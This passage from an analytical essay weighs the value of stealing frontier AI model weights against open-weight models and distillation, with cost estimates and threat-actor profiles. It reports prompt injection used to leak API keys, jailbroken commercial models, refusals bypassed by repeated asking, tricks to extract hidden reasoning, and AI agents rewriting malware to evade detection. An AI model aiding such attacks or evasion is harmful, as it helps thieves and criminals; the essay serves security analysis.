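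This work lengthens $s$ in the formula. If it took 60 person-months, a team of 20 would need at least three months, which is half of a six-month lead. The work would also raise the cost of use, and the thief might end up with a model that ran but performed worse than the original. He might not notice if he had nothing to compare it with. Open-weight models usually come with code or instructions because their developers want people to use them.

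This obstacle is probably smaller in practice. Both participants think a thief who could steal the weights could very likely steal at least some of the code too, and Banerjee says the same about many of the developer's other secrets. The thief might also be able to adapt existing software if the closed model turns out to be similar to published ones. A developer can count on missing code for protection only if it guards the code separately and its model has an unusual design.

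Training methods are harder to recover from the weights than the architecture, but researchers have recovered some information about training data. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, compared a model's weights before and after fine-tuning and searched a large public collection of text for documents that could account for the change. They then trained the original model on those documents. The new model sorted news articles by topic with 80% accuracy, compared with 65% for one trained on randomly chosen documents and 88% for one trained on the real data. The method recovered about two thirds of the real data's benefit over random documents without using any of the real data.

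*WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tries to estimate what share of a model's fine-tuning data came from each source. It blends the original and fine-tuned weights in different proportions to imitate the unseen stages of training between them. At best, its estimates were off by an average of about 5 percentage points for BERT and 10 for GPT-2, both small, old language models.

A thief would have trouble using either method on a frontier model. Both require the weights from before and after fine-tuning, and a thief might have only the finished model. Both also recover information about fine-tuning data, which is only part of what a developer knows. Banerjee suggests that a thief might instead learn trade secrets by asking the right questions of a model trained on its developer's internal documents. A commenter on his essay doubts that developers put such documents in the training data.

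Stolen research methods could be worth more than stolen weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this a "generative advantage", because a company can use one good method to improve many later models. The advantage lasts until others discover the same method or find a better one, which could take weeks or years. A thief who wants to build models may therefore value the code and documents on the same network more than the weights. Freely available weights may reduce his interest in stealing closed weights without affecting his interest in the code and documents.

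### One theft and repeated theft

A stolen model loses its advantage as freely available models improve, but a thief who can steal the next model too can renew that advantage before it disappears.

Suppose that in the invented example closed models also become more valuable by 5 a month, so the best closed model is always worth 30 a month more than the best free one. A thief steals the latest model every three months and keeps using his old copy during the month it takes to set up the new one. Each new model gives him an advantage of 25 a month at first, which falls to 10 by the time he replaces it. Once he has the first model working, his advantage averages 17.5 a month, or 210 a year, compared with a total of 62.5 from a single theft. If each new model could also do something valuable that free models could not do for another six months, he would always have a capability that free models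 lacked.

Banerjee says attackers might get only "one chance", because developers would tighten their security after a theft, but he would not be surprised if attackers got many, since security is hard. The number of chances depends largely on whether the developer notices the theft. A thief who wants to steal again has good reason not to sell or publish the weights, or use them in any way that would make the developer suspicious. The lack of a publicly confirmed theft is therefore weak evidence that none has happened.

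Later thefts may also be easier than the first. The thief can reuse the software he wrote for the first model if the next one has a similar architecture, and he may already have access to the developer's network. The longer he stays there, the more chances he has to take code and research methods as well.

In a warning about the loss of a national lead, *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, argues that rivals who stole weights "could erase potentially years of technological advantage". That seems overstated for a single theft of a released model, because rivals could already download an open-weight model only months behind it. The claim is more plausible if rivals steal an internal model far ahead of the public ones, or keep stealing new models for years.

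The argument against costly security is therefore a stronger objection to preventing every theft than to detecting a thief and removing him from the network. In the invented example, a developer that failed to prevent the first theft but prevented later ones would reduce the thief's gain over the following year by about two thirds. Even if free models are close behind, a developer has good reason to detect the theft of its weights quickly.

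## Training on a closed model's outputs instead of stealing it

A rival developer can give its own model some of a closed model's skills without copying its weights. It can use ordinary access to collect millions of the closed model's answers and train another model on them, which is called distillation. The fourth premise of the argument against costly security is that distillation supplies much of what a thief would otherwise have to steal.

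### How one model learns from another

People usually call the stronger model the teacher and the weaker one the student. The distiller collects questions and tasks of the kind the student should get better at, sends these prompts to the teacher, saves the answers and filters out bad ones, for instance by running the code or checking a mathematical result. The student then learns to predict the teacher's answers one token at a time. Datasets for this stage usually have about a million prompts, according to Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, and good prompts are often harder to get than good answers.

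In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with another OpenAI model. They then further trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages. This small example comes from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, published in AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

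"Distillation" originally meant something narrower. At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. In the method that Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015, the student sees all of these probabilities. If the teacher gives token $x$ the probability $p(x)$ and the student gives it $q(x)$, training minimises

$$-\sum_x p(x)\,\log q(x)$$

which is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. A distiller who has only text sees the one token $x^*$ that the teacher happened to choose, and minimises $-\log q(x^*)$ instead.

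Suppose a teacher model reads a list of symptoms and gives 60% to one illness, 30% to a second and 10% to a third. The full probabilities show all three, while a written answer might name only the first illness. If the distiller asked the same question hundreds of times, the answers would come out in roughly those proportions. Text can therefore teach the student the same thing in principle, but the student needs far more of it. Closed developers' interfaces don't provide the information needed for the original method, as Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out, so anyone distilling a closed model has to rely on text.

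Closed developers often hide the model's step-by-step reasoning too, which is the part distillers most want. Lambert thinks it would be very hard to train on the answers without that reasoning. Distillers try to get around this by tricking the model, for example by showing it a finished answer and asking it to imagine and write out the reasoning behind it.

A stronger model can also serve as a grader in reinforcement learning. A program can check whether a sum is right but not whether a legal memo is good, so the distiller has the teacher score the student's attempts against a list of criteria. Training then makes the student more likely to produce answers like those that scored well. The student learns from its own attempts, and the teacher supplies only the scores. Lambert doubts that this helps much, because such scores are unreliable and the strongest models cost too much to use on that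 scale.

### DeepSeek's small models

The six small models that DeepSeek published alongside R1 in January 2025 are a well-documented case. They are obsolete now, but DeepSeek controlled both the teacher and the students and published the scores, which outsiders rarely get to see. It trained the students on about 800,000 examples, which Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates at roughly 4 billion tokens. Four of the students, all based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, compare with R1 as follows.

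| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH (easier mathematics) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen-32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen-14B student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen-7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen-1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

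Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token. R1 has 671 billion parameters in total, so even the largest student in the table is about a twentieth of its size.

The 7-billion-parameter student lost less than 5 points on MATH but more than 22 on each of the other tests, so the copy would have looked nearly perfect on MATH alone. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%, and the student beat that score by only about half as much as R1 did. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad range of abilities.

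DeepSeek used only R1's text for this, which is all an outsider would have had. But R1 shows its full reasoning and DeepSeek could query it without limit, so someone copying a closed model should expect to do worse with the same number of examples.

### The campaigns against American models

DeepSeek was under suspicion before it released R1. In 2024, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly connected to the company taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, according to Just Security. OpenAI began raising the matter privately soon after R1 came out. In February 2026, it told a US House committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American companies' work and had found new ways to disguise its requests, the Taipei Times (2026) reported.

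Later that month Anthropic gave much more detail in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers.

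Anthropic said it had traced some of the requests to particular researchers at DeepSeek and to senior staff at Moonshot. DeepSeek had used Claude as a grader and asked it for inoffensive ways to answer questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to avoid those subjects. MiniMax accounted for most of the traffic. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax switched nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours.

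Anthropic then accused Alibaba of a larger campaign, with 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June 2026. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) describes the letter to two senators in which Anthropic made the accusation. Anthropic competes with all four companies and argues for tighter export controls on chips, including in its February account. But other companies have reported similar activity. Google has found attempts to extract Gemini's abilities, according to Just Security.

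On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models on an industrial scale. They called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy (quoted in CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*). They alleged that Moonshot alone had used 18 American models. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns, but SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that they offered no direct evidence that the government had organised them.

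According to SecureWorld's summary, DeepSeek's campaign fed the training of V3 and R1, and its targets included GPT-5, Grok 4 and several versions of Claude. Most of those models came out after January 2025, so they could have helped with DeepSeek's later updates but not with the original V3 and R1. The agencies also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million training figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained by distillation. The figure does leave out a great deal, but the cost of distilling these later models can't be part of it.

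China's replies have been inconsistent. In July its Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, while arguing that distillation was common in both countries (translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*). An American official told Reuters that in talks in Chengdu the same month, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but promised nothing specific. The denial is hard to believe, because Alibaba researchers published a paper in 2025 describing how they used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to make training data for small Qwen models.

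The defence is much stronger than the denial. Distillation is legal in itself, and developers routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. Nvidia trained its latest Nemotron models largely on the outputs of Chinese open-weight models, according to Interconnects' *The distillation panic*. When a lawyer asked Elon Musk in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models, he answered "Partly." The White House accused Moonshot in July of copying Anthropic's Fable, but its technology adviser Michael Kratsios said legitimate distillation "plays a vital role" in open innovation (Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026)). Lambert would rather call the offence jailbreaking or API abuse, because the Chinese campaigns differ from ordinary distillation in their use of false accounts and tricks for extracting hidden reasoning.

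### How much of the short lag it explains

The number of exchanges means little without a comparison to what training requires. Interconnects assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. The rough figures below use that assumption for all four companies, along with Claude Opus 4.6's list price of $25 per million output tokens.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Tokens | Cost at list price |
|---|---|---|---|
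| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5–3.8 billion | $40,000–$90,000 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34–85 billion | $0.9–2.1 million |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130–325 billion | $3–8 million |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 290–720 billion | $7–18 million |

These amounts are small compared with the data used to train a model from scratch. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, about twenty times the highest figure for Alibaba. But distillers use the teacher's answers mainly in the later stages of training, which need much less data. Olmo 3, an open model that Lambert helped build at the American research institute Ai2, used 20 billion tokens of worked examples. Moonshot and MiniMax could each have collected more than that from Claude alone. But if the average exchange was only 1,000 tokens long, Moonshot would have collected 3.4 billion.

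Lambert thinks this much data could meaningfully improve a model, though he expects DeepSeek's data to have a negligible effect. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are about a fifth of the number of examples it used to train R1's student models, so "negligible" may slightly understate the effect on a narrow skill, but it is probably right for a whole frontier model. Lambert also warns against judging by quantity. Answers from a strong teacher sometimes make the student worse, and the best teacher is often not the strongest model.

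People disagree widely about distillation's overall effect. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Brundage thought in 2025 that people sometimes overstated the effect and that the science of distillation was "still fairly early". He had not seen conclusive proof that R1 was partly a distillation of o1.

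Epoch AI guessed that distillation could cut the computing power needed for broadly similar abilities several-fold, but probably not tenfold. It based this on the scores of models distilled from R1, the data savings reported for Olmo 3 and the performance of OpenAI's "mini" models, and called the evidence patchy. For comparison, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

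Even a threefold compute saving would equal about 13 months of progress in algorithms, based on Lin and Heim's estimate that the computing power needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. If distillation saved that much, developers who lost it might fall a year further behind. The actual delay would probably be shorter, because they could instead distill from strong open-weight models that are already available and that anyone may query as often as they like.

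Lambert also expects the effect to shrink because reinforcement learning, which needs the student's own attempts rather than the teacher's, now accounts for more of a model's final performance. Producing those attempts takes most of the computing power. He thinks distillation is most useful for getting started in an unfamiliar field, such as research-level physics, but a long series of other steps remains after that. Lambert has built models by distillation himself, so he is better informed than most but also has an interest in keeping the technique respectable.

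The agencies accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on outputs from Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 37 days later, and Commerce Department restrictions forced Anthropic to disable Fable for part of that time. Lambert therefore thinks Fable probably had no effect on Kimi K3. Moonshot could have added some of Fable's answers late in training, but a model available so briefly seems unlikely to be the main source of Kimi K3's abilities. Older Claude models could have contributed much more.

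The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Kimi K3 was weak at hacking because Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking questions, so Claude's answers contain little on the subject. This may be true of Kimi K3, but the agencies also accused Z.ai of distillation, and its GLM-5.3 came close to Claude Mythos Preview at hacking only a month later.

GLM-5.3 is also good evidence that developers can catch up with a model they cannot distil. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so Z.ai could hardly have collected its answers in bulk, yet GLM-5.3 came close to it in about four months. Z.ai may have learned a good deal from other American models in that time, including GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview fairly closely on some tests. Distillation therefore probably shortens the lag, perhaps by months in some skills, but nobody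 has proved that it is the main reason the lag is short.

### Distillation compared with theft

Distillation can cost about as much as theft. At list prices, the larger distillation campaigns would have cost several million dollars, close to the $10 million that RAND allows for a routine operation by a leading state's spies. Resellers charge much less than list price, so the real cost may have been lower. In *What I learned this week*, Dwarkesh Patel supposes that capturing most of a frontier model's ability would take a trillion tokens, which he estimates would cost $25 million. He says he has no idea whether a trillion is the right number, but a large company could afford even ten times that cost.

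The distiller also needs a good model to start from, computing power and people who know how to train it. Alibaba has all of these but a criminal gang does not, so the gang can benefit from distillation only by downloading a model that somebody else has distilled and published. The lag between closed and open-weight models already includes that benefit, because it is measured by the accused companies' best-known open-weight models, such as Kimi and GLM. Someone who argues that free models are only six months behind, and then adds distillation as a further substitute for theft, is partly counting the same benefit twice.

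Distillation is a separate substitute for stealing weights only for organisations that can do it in private, as some can. Chinese military researchers have trained systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), which describes a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents. Buying access to the models would have been far easier for them than breaking into either company.

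A model trained on a closed model's outputs is a less faithful copy than a stolen one. The smaller models trained on R1's outputs show how much ability can be lost, and this kind of training also misses whatever the closed model's filters keep out of its answers. A stolen model keeps all of its original abilities, including those the developer doesn't sell, which may be what a thief interested in hacking or weapons wants most. Brundage also expects cases where a thief would need the actual weights because it matters which base model (the model before fine-tuning) he has.

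Distillation also takes longer than theft, because the distiller has to collect the answers and then train on them. Epoch AI suggests about three months for a new training run, even if the follower understood the leader's methods on the day of release. A thief who already has the right software can use the stolen model almost at once, but one who needs several months to get an unfamiliar model running loses most of this advantage.

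Theft is easier to hide than distillation, because a distiller has to send every question through the developer's servers. Anthropic caught MiniMax distilling its models before MiniMax had released the model it was training. But catching a distiller does less good than catching a thief who is still inside the network, because the distiller keeps the answers it has already collected. A distiller also risks less than a thief, since it may only have broken a contract.

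For a rival developer, stealing a model's weights and distilling the model can work well together. With the stolen weights, the developer can see the teacher model's full probabilities and hidden reasoning, query it without limit, and switch off its filters. Lambert says developers increasingly use on-policy distillation, in which the student model generates text and the teacher provides its probabilities for each token. Interfaces that return only the teacher's own text can't be used for this. If the method keeps spreading, a developer will gain more from having a teacher's weights than from querying it through an API.

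### Defences and what they cost users

Anthropic looks for unusual patterns, such as tens of thousands of similar prompts about one narrow skill, and shares what it finds with other developers and cloud companies. Distillers avoid attention by spreading their requests across many accounts. Alibaba's campaign averaged about 26 exchanges per account per day, which is normal for a programmer who uses Claude at work, so a developer has to compare many accounts to notice the pattern.

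DSHR (2026) argues in *Distilling The Moat* that defenders cannot win this contest. He points to a network of about five million internet addresses used to scrape websites, and calculates that it could have carried all of MiniMax's requests with fewer than three from each address. This shows that blocking addresses won't work, but the distiller would also need accounts, and developers can make those harder to get. Anthropic has tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which also burdens honest students and small companies.

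Hiding the model's reasoning also stops users from checking how it reached an answer. Patel doubts that hiding it works, because the distiller can tell the model to write its working somewhere else, or train his own model to reconstruct the missing steps. He also thinks the most valuable thing to copy is how a model uses tools to do things like edit files and run commands. Much of that happens on the customer's computer, where the developer can't hide it.

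The American agencies recommended giving suspected distillers slightly worse answers without telling them. A distiller who knew would move to another account. But a business running thousands of similar requests, or a researcher testing the model, could easily look like a distiller. As The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out, a paying customer flagged by mistake gets worse answers and has no way of finding out.

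A developer could also stop selling API access and offer only its own apps. Interconnects says this is possible but argues that no leading company would risk it, because the API is too important to the business. Brundage said in 2025 that it seems hard to defend against distillation without making the product less useful. Weights are easier to protect in this respect because customers never need access to them.

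Some people would let a certain amount of distillation continue. Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected, argues that companies which depend on it never learn the techniques they would need to take the lead. Cutting them off might give America a short-term advantage but make its rivals stronger later. This argument is speculative, and DeepSeek's and Z.ai's research suggests the accused companies are learning those techniques anyway.

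### Models that nobody outside can query

A well-equipped rival that wants the ordinary commercial abilities of a released model would gain little by stealing its weights, because it can get many of those abilities by training on the model's API outputs for a few million dollars. Some have concluded that guarding weights is therefore pointless. That is roughly right for such a rival, but wrong for a thief who wants abilities that the model's filters block, or one who cannot train a model.

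It is also wrong for any model that outsiders cannot query, which leads to the other conclusion, that distillation makes withheld weights more valuable. Epoch AI notes that developers could keep their most powerful models for themselves or for selected customers, which would make it hard for rivals to keep up by distillation. Theft would then be the only quick way to get such a model. In the earlier example based on Commey's model, an attacker waited four months on average for a substitute. Without distillation, he would wait six, so a stolen copy would stay useful 50% longer. The difference would be greater if open-weight developers also slowed down because they had no stronger model to distill.

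In Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, Xu argues that restricting models like Mythos and Fable would only temporarily set back the companies that rely on distillation, which are mostly the smaller independent ones. He adds that not every Chinese developer needs to distill. GLM-5.3's quick progress towards Mythos Preview supports his view. So withholding a model probably makes its weights more valuable to a thief for some months, not indefinitely.

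Withholding a model does not completely prevent rivals from distilling it. Leading developers use internal models to write training data for the models they sell, and Interconnects gives this as one reason Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once better than the larger Opus then on sale. A rival who distils the public model therefore gains some of the internal model's ability indirectly. Unlike a thief with the internal weights, the rival has to wait for the developer to release the public model and gets only what its filters let through.

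## What states, criminals and terrorists would gain from theft

Spy agencies, extortion gangs and terrorists want different things from a model than a rival developer does. They also differ in whether they could steal the weights, run them and withstand the consequences of being found out. So open weights may be a good substitute for stolen ones for some of these groups and a poor substitute for others.

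### What it costs to run a frontier model

Closed developers rarely disclose how large their models are, so Moonshot's Kimi K3 will have to stand in for a stolen one. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. At 4 bits each, and 8 bits to a byte, they take up

$$\frac{2.8 \times 10^{12} \times 4}{8} = 1.4 \times 10^{12} \text{ bytes}$$

or 1.4 terabytes, which is also the size that Forkast gives for the published weights.

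To run at a useful speed, the model has to fit in the memory of AI accelerators, the chips that data centres use for this work. One common type has 141 gigabytes. Ten of them hold 1,410 gigabytes, just enough for the weights but with almost no room for the text the model is working on. Servers usually contain eight accelerators, so in practice a user would want two servers, or 16 accelerators.

Rental prices vary a lot. If an accelerator rents for $3 an hour, 16 would cost $48 an hour, or about $35,000 a month. At $2 an hour, the price DeepSeek assumed for its older chips, they would cost $23,000 a month. Amodei's figures for DeepSeek's stock of chips work out to $20,000 each, so buying 16 at that price would cost $320,000, not including the rest of the servers or the electricity.

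A stolen model could need more hardware than this. The same model would take up 5.6 terabytes and need 40 accelerators if the developer had stored it at 16 bits per parameter. The thief could compress it to 4 bits per parameter, usually with some loss of quality. A patient user could also keep most of the weights in ordinary computer memory, which is cheaper but much slower.

People who use open-weight models rarely pay for whole servers, because hosting companies share each one among many customers. In July 2026, AISI calculated what its hacking tests cost at developers' advertised prices.

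| AISI's test | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| One 100-million-token attempt on a cyber range | $85 (Claude Opus 4.6) | $46 (GLM-5.2) |
| One 100-million-token attempt on a cyber range | $85 (Claude Opus 4.5) | $1.19 (DeepSeek V4-Pro) |
| One short task | $15.17 (Claude Opus 4.6) | $6.12 (GLM-5.2) |
| One short task | $12.50 (Claude Opus 4.5) | $0.28 (DeepSeek V4-Pro) |

The short-task costs cover only tasks that both models in the pair solved every time, which excludes the hard ones. V4-Pro also got less far on the ranges, so it achieved less for its $1.19. For the newer and stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro, Faisal reports that each successful run on AISI's later ranges cost about $42. The model failed seven of its ten attempts on the easiest range. If failed runs cost as much as successful ones, each break-in there cost about $140, including the failures.

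These prices add to the appeal of open weights. Renting two servers costs $35,000 a month, which would buy about 750 attempts with GLM-5.2 from a hosting company. No lawful company would host a stolen model, so the thief has to pay for the servers even when they are idle. That extra cost would deter a lone extremist but matter little to a spy agency.

### Comparing the thieves

The table gives rough judgements about each kind of thief. They assume a developer with decent security, somewhere around RAND's SL3.

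| Thief | Could it steal the weights? | Could it run them? | Main substitutes | Cost of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Probably | Yes | Chinese models, accounts with American companies, distillation | Sanctions, tighter chip controls |
| Russia, Iran, North Korea | Russia probably, the others perhaps | Yes, for small teams | Chinese open-weight models, accounts with American companies | Low, given existing sanctions |
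| Profit-seeking criminals | Rarely, unless an insider helps | Larger gangs could | Stolen accounts, open-weight models | Prison |
| Terrorists | Almost certainly not | Very few could | Open-weight models | The end of the plot |
| Insiders | Sometimes | No need, if they sell or publish | None, if the motive is money or revenge | Prison and a lost career |
| Activists | Unlikely | No need, if they publish | None | Prison |

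Labels like "terrorist" cover very different groups. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) proposes describing attackers instead by their technical skill, prior knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A small cell with two trained biologists and a year to spare could do more with a model than a richer group with neither. Zhang designed the scheme for developers deciding whether to publish weights, but it applies equally well to theft.

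### China

China would gain less than any other state from stealing the weights of a released American model. Chinese companies publish the best open-weight models and may have better unpublished ones. They have also trained their models on the outputs of American models. A Chinese spy agency that wanted a capable model without an American company watching could run a Chinese one on a few servers.

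Chinese hackers have used American closed models. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a state-sponsored group using Claude against roughly 30 organisations, and it confirmed a handful of successful break-ins (*Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*). Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes several Chinese groups using Gemini in late 2025. One used it several days a week for research and debugging. Another posed as a security researcher and had Gemini plan tests of particular American targets.

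Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group of Chinese speakers, probably based in Changsha, who targeted about fifty organisations with Claude's help. Two of them were undergraduates. One of their automated workflows found more than a dozen possible new flaws in network equipment in one month.

These groups chose American models, whose developers could expose them, even though DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models were free. That counts against the claim that free models are good enough. But it also shows how little they needed to steal, since accounts gave them what they wanted. The evidence is also lopsided, because Anthropic and Google can see people misusing their own models but not what anybody does with a downloaded copy of DeepSeek. Chinese hackers may use Chinese models far more often than American ones.

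China would gain much more from an unreleased model. It has the engineers and probably enough chips to use the model to help train its own models or speed up its research. No other state on the list could do this on the same scale. China is also best able to benefit from code and research methods stolen along with the weights.

A proven theft would, however, strengthen the case in Washington for tighter chip controls, which could hurt Chinese developers for longer than one stolen model would help them. It is hard to tell how much this deters anyone. Public accusations of distillation have so far done little visible harm to the accused companies.

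### Russia, Iran and North Korea

What these countries would gain from a stolen model depends on how much better it is than the Chinese open-weight models they can already download. The gain would look much larger if the stolen model were compared with what they could build themselves, because none of them has a developer near the frontier.

All three also use American models through accounts. In the best documented case, a Russian espionage group used Claude against more than 20 organisations, most of them in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, links it to a hacking group that Western agencies attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The spies' AI agents tested their malware against security products and kept rewriting it until it was no longer detected. The spies also stole a complete software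 kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days taking it apart, so they do steal technology when they see a use for it.

Google Threat Intelligence Group found an Iranian group using Gemini to research its targets and invent believable identities for approaching them. A North Korean group that poses as corporate recruiters used Gemini to look up technical jobs and salaries at large cybersecurity and defence companies. Posing as recruiters might also work on engineers at an AI company, and would be easier than breaking into its network.

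Anthropic could cut off the Russian group because every request went through its servers. The group could have avoided this by running a stolen copy of Claude, but also by running a free copy of GLM or Kimi. These states would therefore benefit from theft only where the stolen model could do something the free ones could not.

In the summer of 2026, for example, a thief with the weights of Mythos 5 would have had a hacking tool that neither free models nor ordinary accounts could provide. None of the hacking cases that Anthropic reported involved its Fable or Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards than its other models. Those safeguards may have worked, or the attackers may have been content with weaker models. The thief's advantage would have lasted about five months, until Moonshot published the similarly capable Kimi K3.1 Pro, which refused none of the tasks that AISI gave it. A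 thief who took Anthropic's or OpenAI's best model in December would have had a new advantage.

Such an advantage could be valuable even if it was brief. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* cites a broker's 2024 offer of $5–7 million for a previously unknown way to break into an iPhone. Two such attacks would cost at least as much as RAND allows for a routine operation by a leading state. If a stolen model could produce several that no free model could find, the theft would pay for itself. But the same paper warns that finding a flaw is far from having a working attack. Brokers pay these prices for attacks that are reliable, hard to detect and exclusive to the buyer, and a model that finds many flaws may produce few such attacks.

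Zhang notes that Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. If open-weight models lag further behind closed ones in biology than in hacking, which nobody has properly tested, a modest state weapons programme could gain more from stolen weights than the government's hackers would.

Diplomatic pressure would do little to deter these three, because they are already under heavy sanctions and another hacking accusation would change little. If they were discovered, they would mainly lose access to the developer's network.

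### Criminals who want money

Most profitable crimes do not require the best model. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* reports that attackers got in with stolen passwords in 22% of the breaches in Verizon's 2025 survey, through software flaws in 20% and through fraudulent messages in 16%. Attackers choose the cheapest route, so a model that is better at finding obscure flaws may not increase their income much.

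By 2025, criminal networks were already using DeepSeek's open-weight models to write programs that steal passwords and payment details, according to a finding by the security company Check Point cited in CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*. Safeguards would not have been much of an obstacle. When V4-Pro refused some of AISI's tasks in 2026, the testers got past the refusals by asking a few more times.

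But many criminals prefer closed models, and they can get access more easily by stealing API keys than by stealing weights. An API key is a code that lets a customer's software use a paid account. Anthropic says criminals can sell stolen keys, use them to get free computing power, and hide their identity, since the activity appears to come from the key's owner. In one case, extortionists linked to the ShinyHunters group used a victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

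Some criminal services that claim to have their own model actually use closed ones. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that one such service, Xanthorox, relied on commercial models that its operators had jailbroken. They would have had less reason to do this if they had found it cheaper to run their own model. Stolen API keys are probably a closer substitute for stolen weights than open-weight models are, at least until the developer notices the theft.

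One Russian-speaking gang wanted more than this, and said its aim was to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. The gang had previously broken into hotel-booking and financial companies, demanding $1.5–2.5 million after one theft. When it turned to AI companies, it planted malicious instructions in the system that one company used to test models, which made the system reveal the company's API keys. From the same machines, it attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. Anthropic says the gang tried more than a dozen routes, all of which failed, and never got into Anthropic's own systems.

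The gang wanted access, and there is no indication that it tried to copy the weights. But this is the clearest public sign that criminals see value in models nobody sells. Neither open weights nor a key stolen from a customer could have given the gang access to such models. It also targeted companies that work with Anthropic, such as suppliers and testers, which may be easier to breach than Anthropic itself.

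A gang that makes a million dollars from one victim could afford two servers for more than two years. Stealing the weights would be much harder. The gang would probably have to bribe somebody or attack a developer with poor security. The theft would also attract far more attention from police and intelligence agencies than another attack on a hotel chain, and the stolen model might bring in little extra money.

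### Terrorists

A terrorist group would value a model mainly for help with mass killing, so the worry is about biological weapons more than ordinary hacking. It could hardly break into a leading AI company, and it might also struggle to run the servers a stolen model would need. But it could rent access to an open-weight model from a hosting company, or run a smaller one itself.

There is some evidence that free models would serve a terrorist nearly as well as a stolen closed model. Zhang describes tests that OpenAI ran before publishing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. On questions about the practical know-how and troubleshooting involved in dangerous biology, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models did about as well, and the best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

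That result is well over a year old, and answering questions about laboratory work is much easier than doing it. The gap may also have been narrow only because the test had become too easy to separate the models. Closed models could since have pulled ahead in ways that matter, such as guiding a novice through a long procedure, without anyone publishing a comparison.

How terrorists use models is even less clear. Anthropic's September report has a section on biological misuse, and WDBO, an American radio station, reports that one user asked Claude for help with making a virus more harmful. It is hard to tell from such a request who is asking or whether they could carry out the work. Nobody would have known about the request if the user had made it to a downloaded model.

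The evidence on all these groups has the same gap. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious hacking in the year to March 2026, but no comparable study of open-weight models exists, because nobody can monitor their use. Even closed developers reveal only part of what they see. Martin points out, for example, that Anthropic's September report gives no figures for the overall scale of misuse.

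### Insiders and activists

An employee with access to the weights is already past most of the obstacles that would stop an outsider, and doesn't need servers or a use for the model. He might sell the weights to a state, take them to a competitor, or publish them out of anger or conviction. He couldn't achieve any of these aims with an open-weight model. A state or competitor would pay less for the weights if free models were close behind, but that wouldn't deter an employee who wanted revenge.

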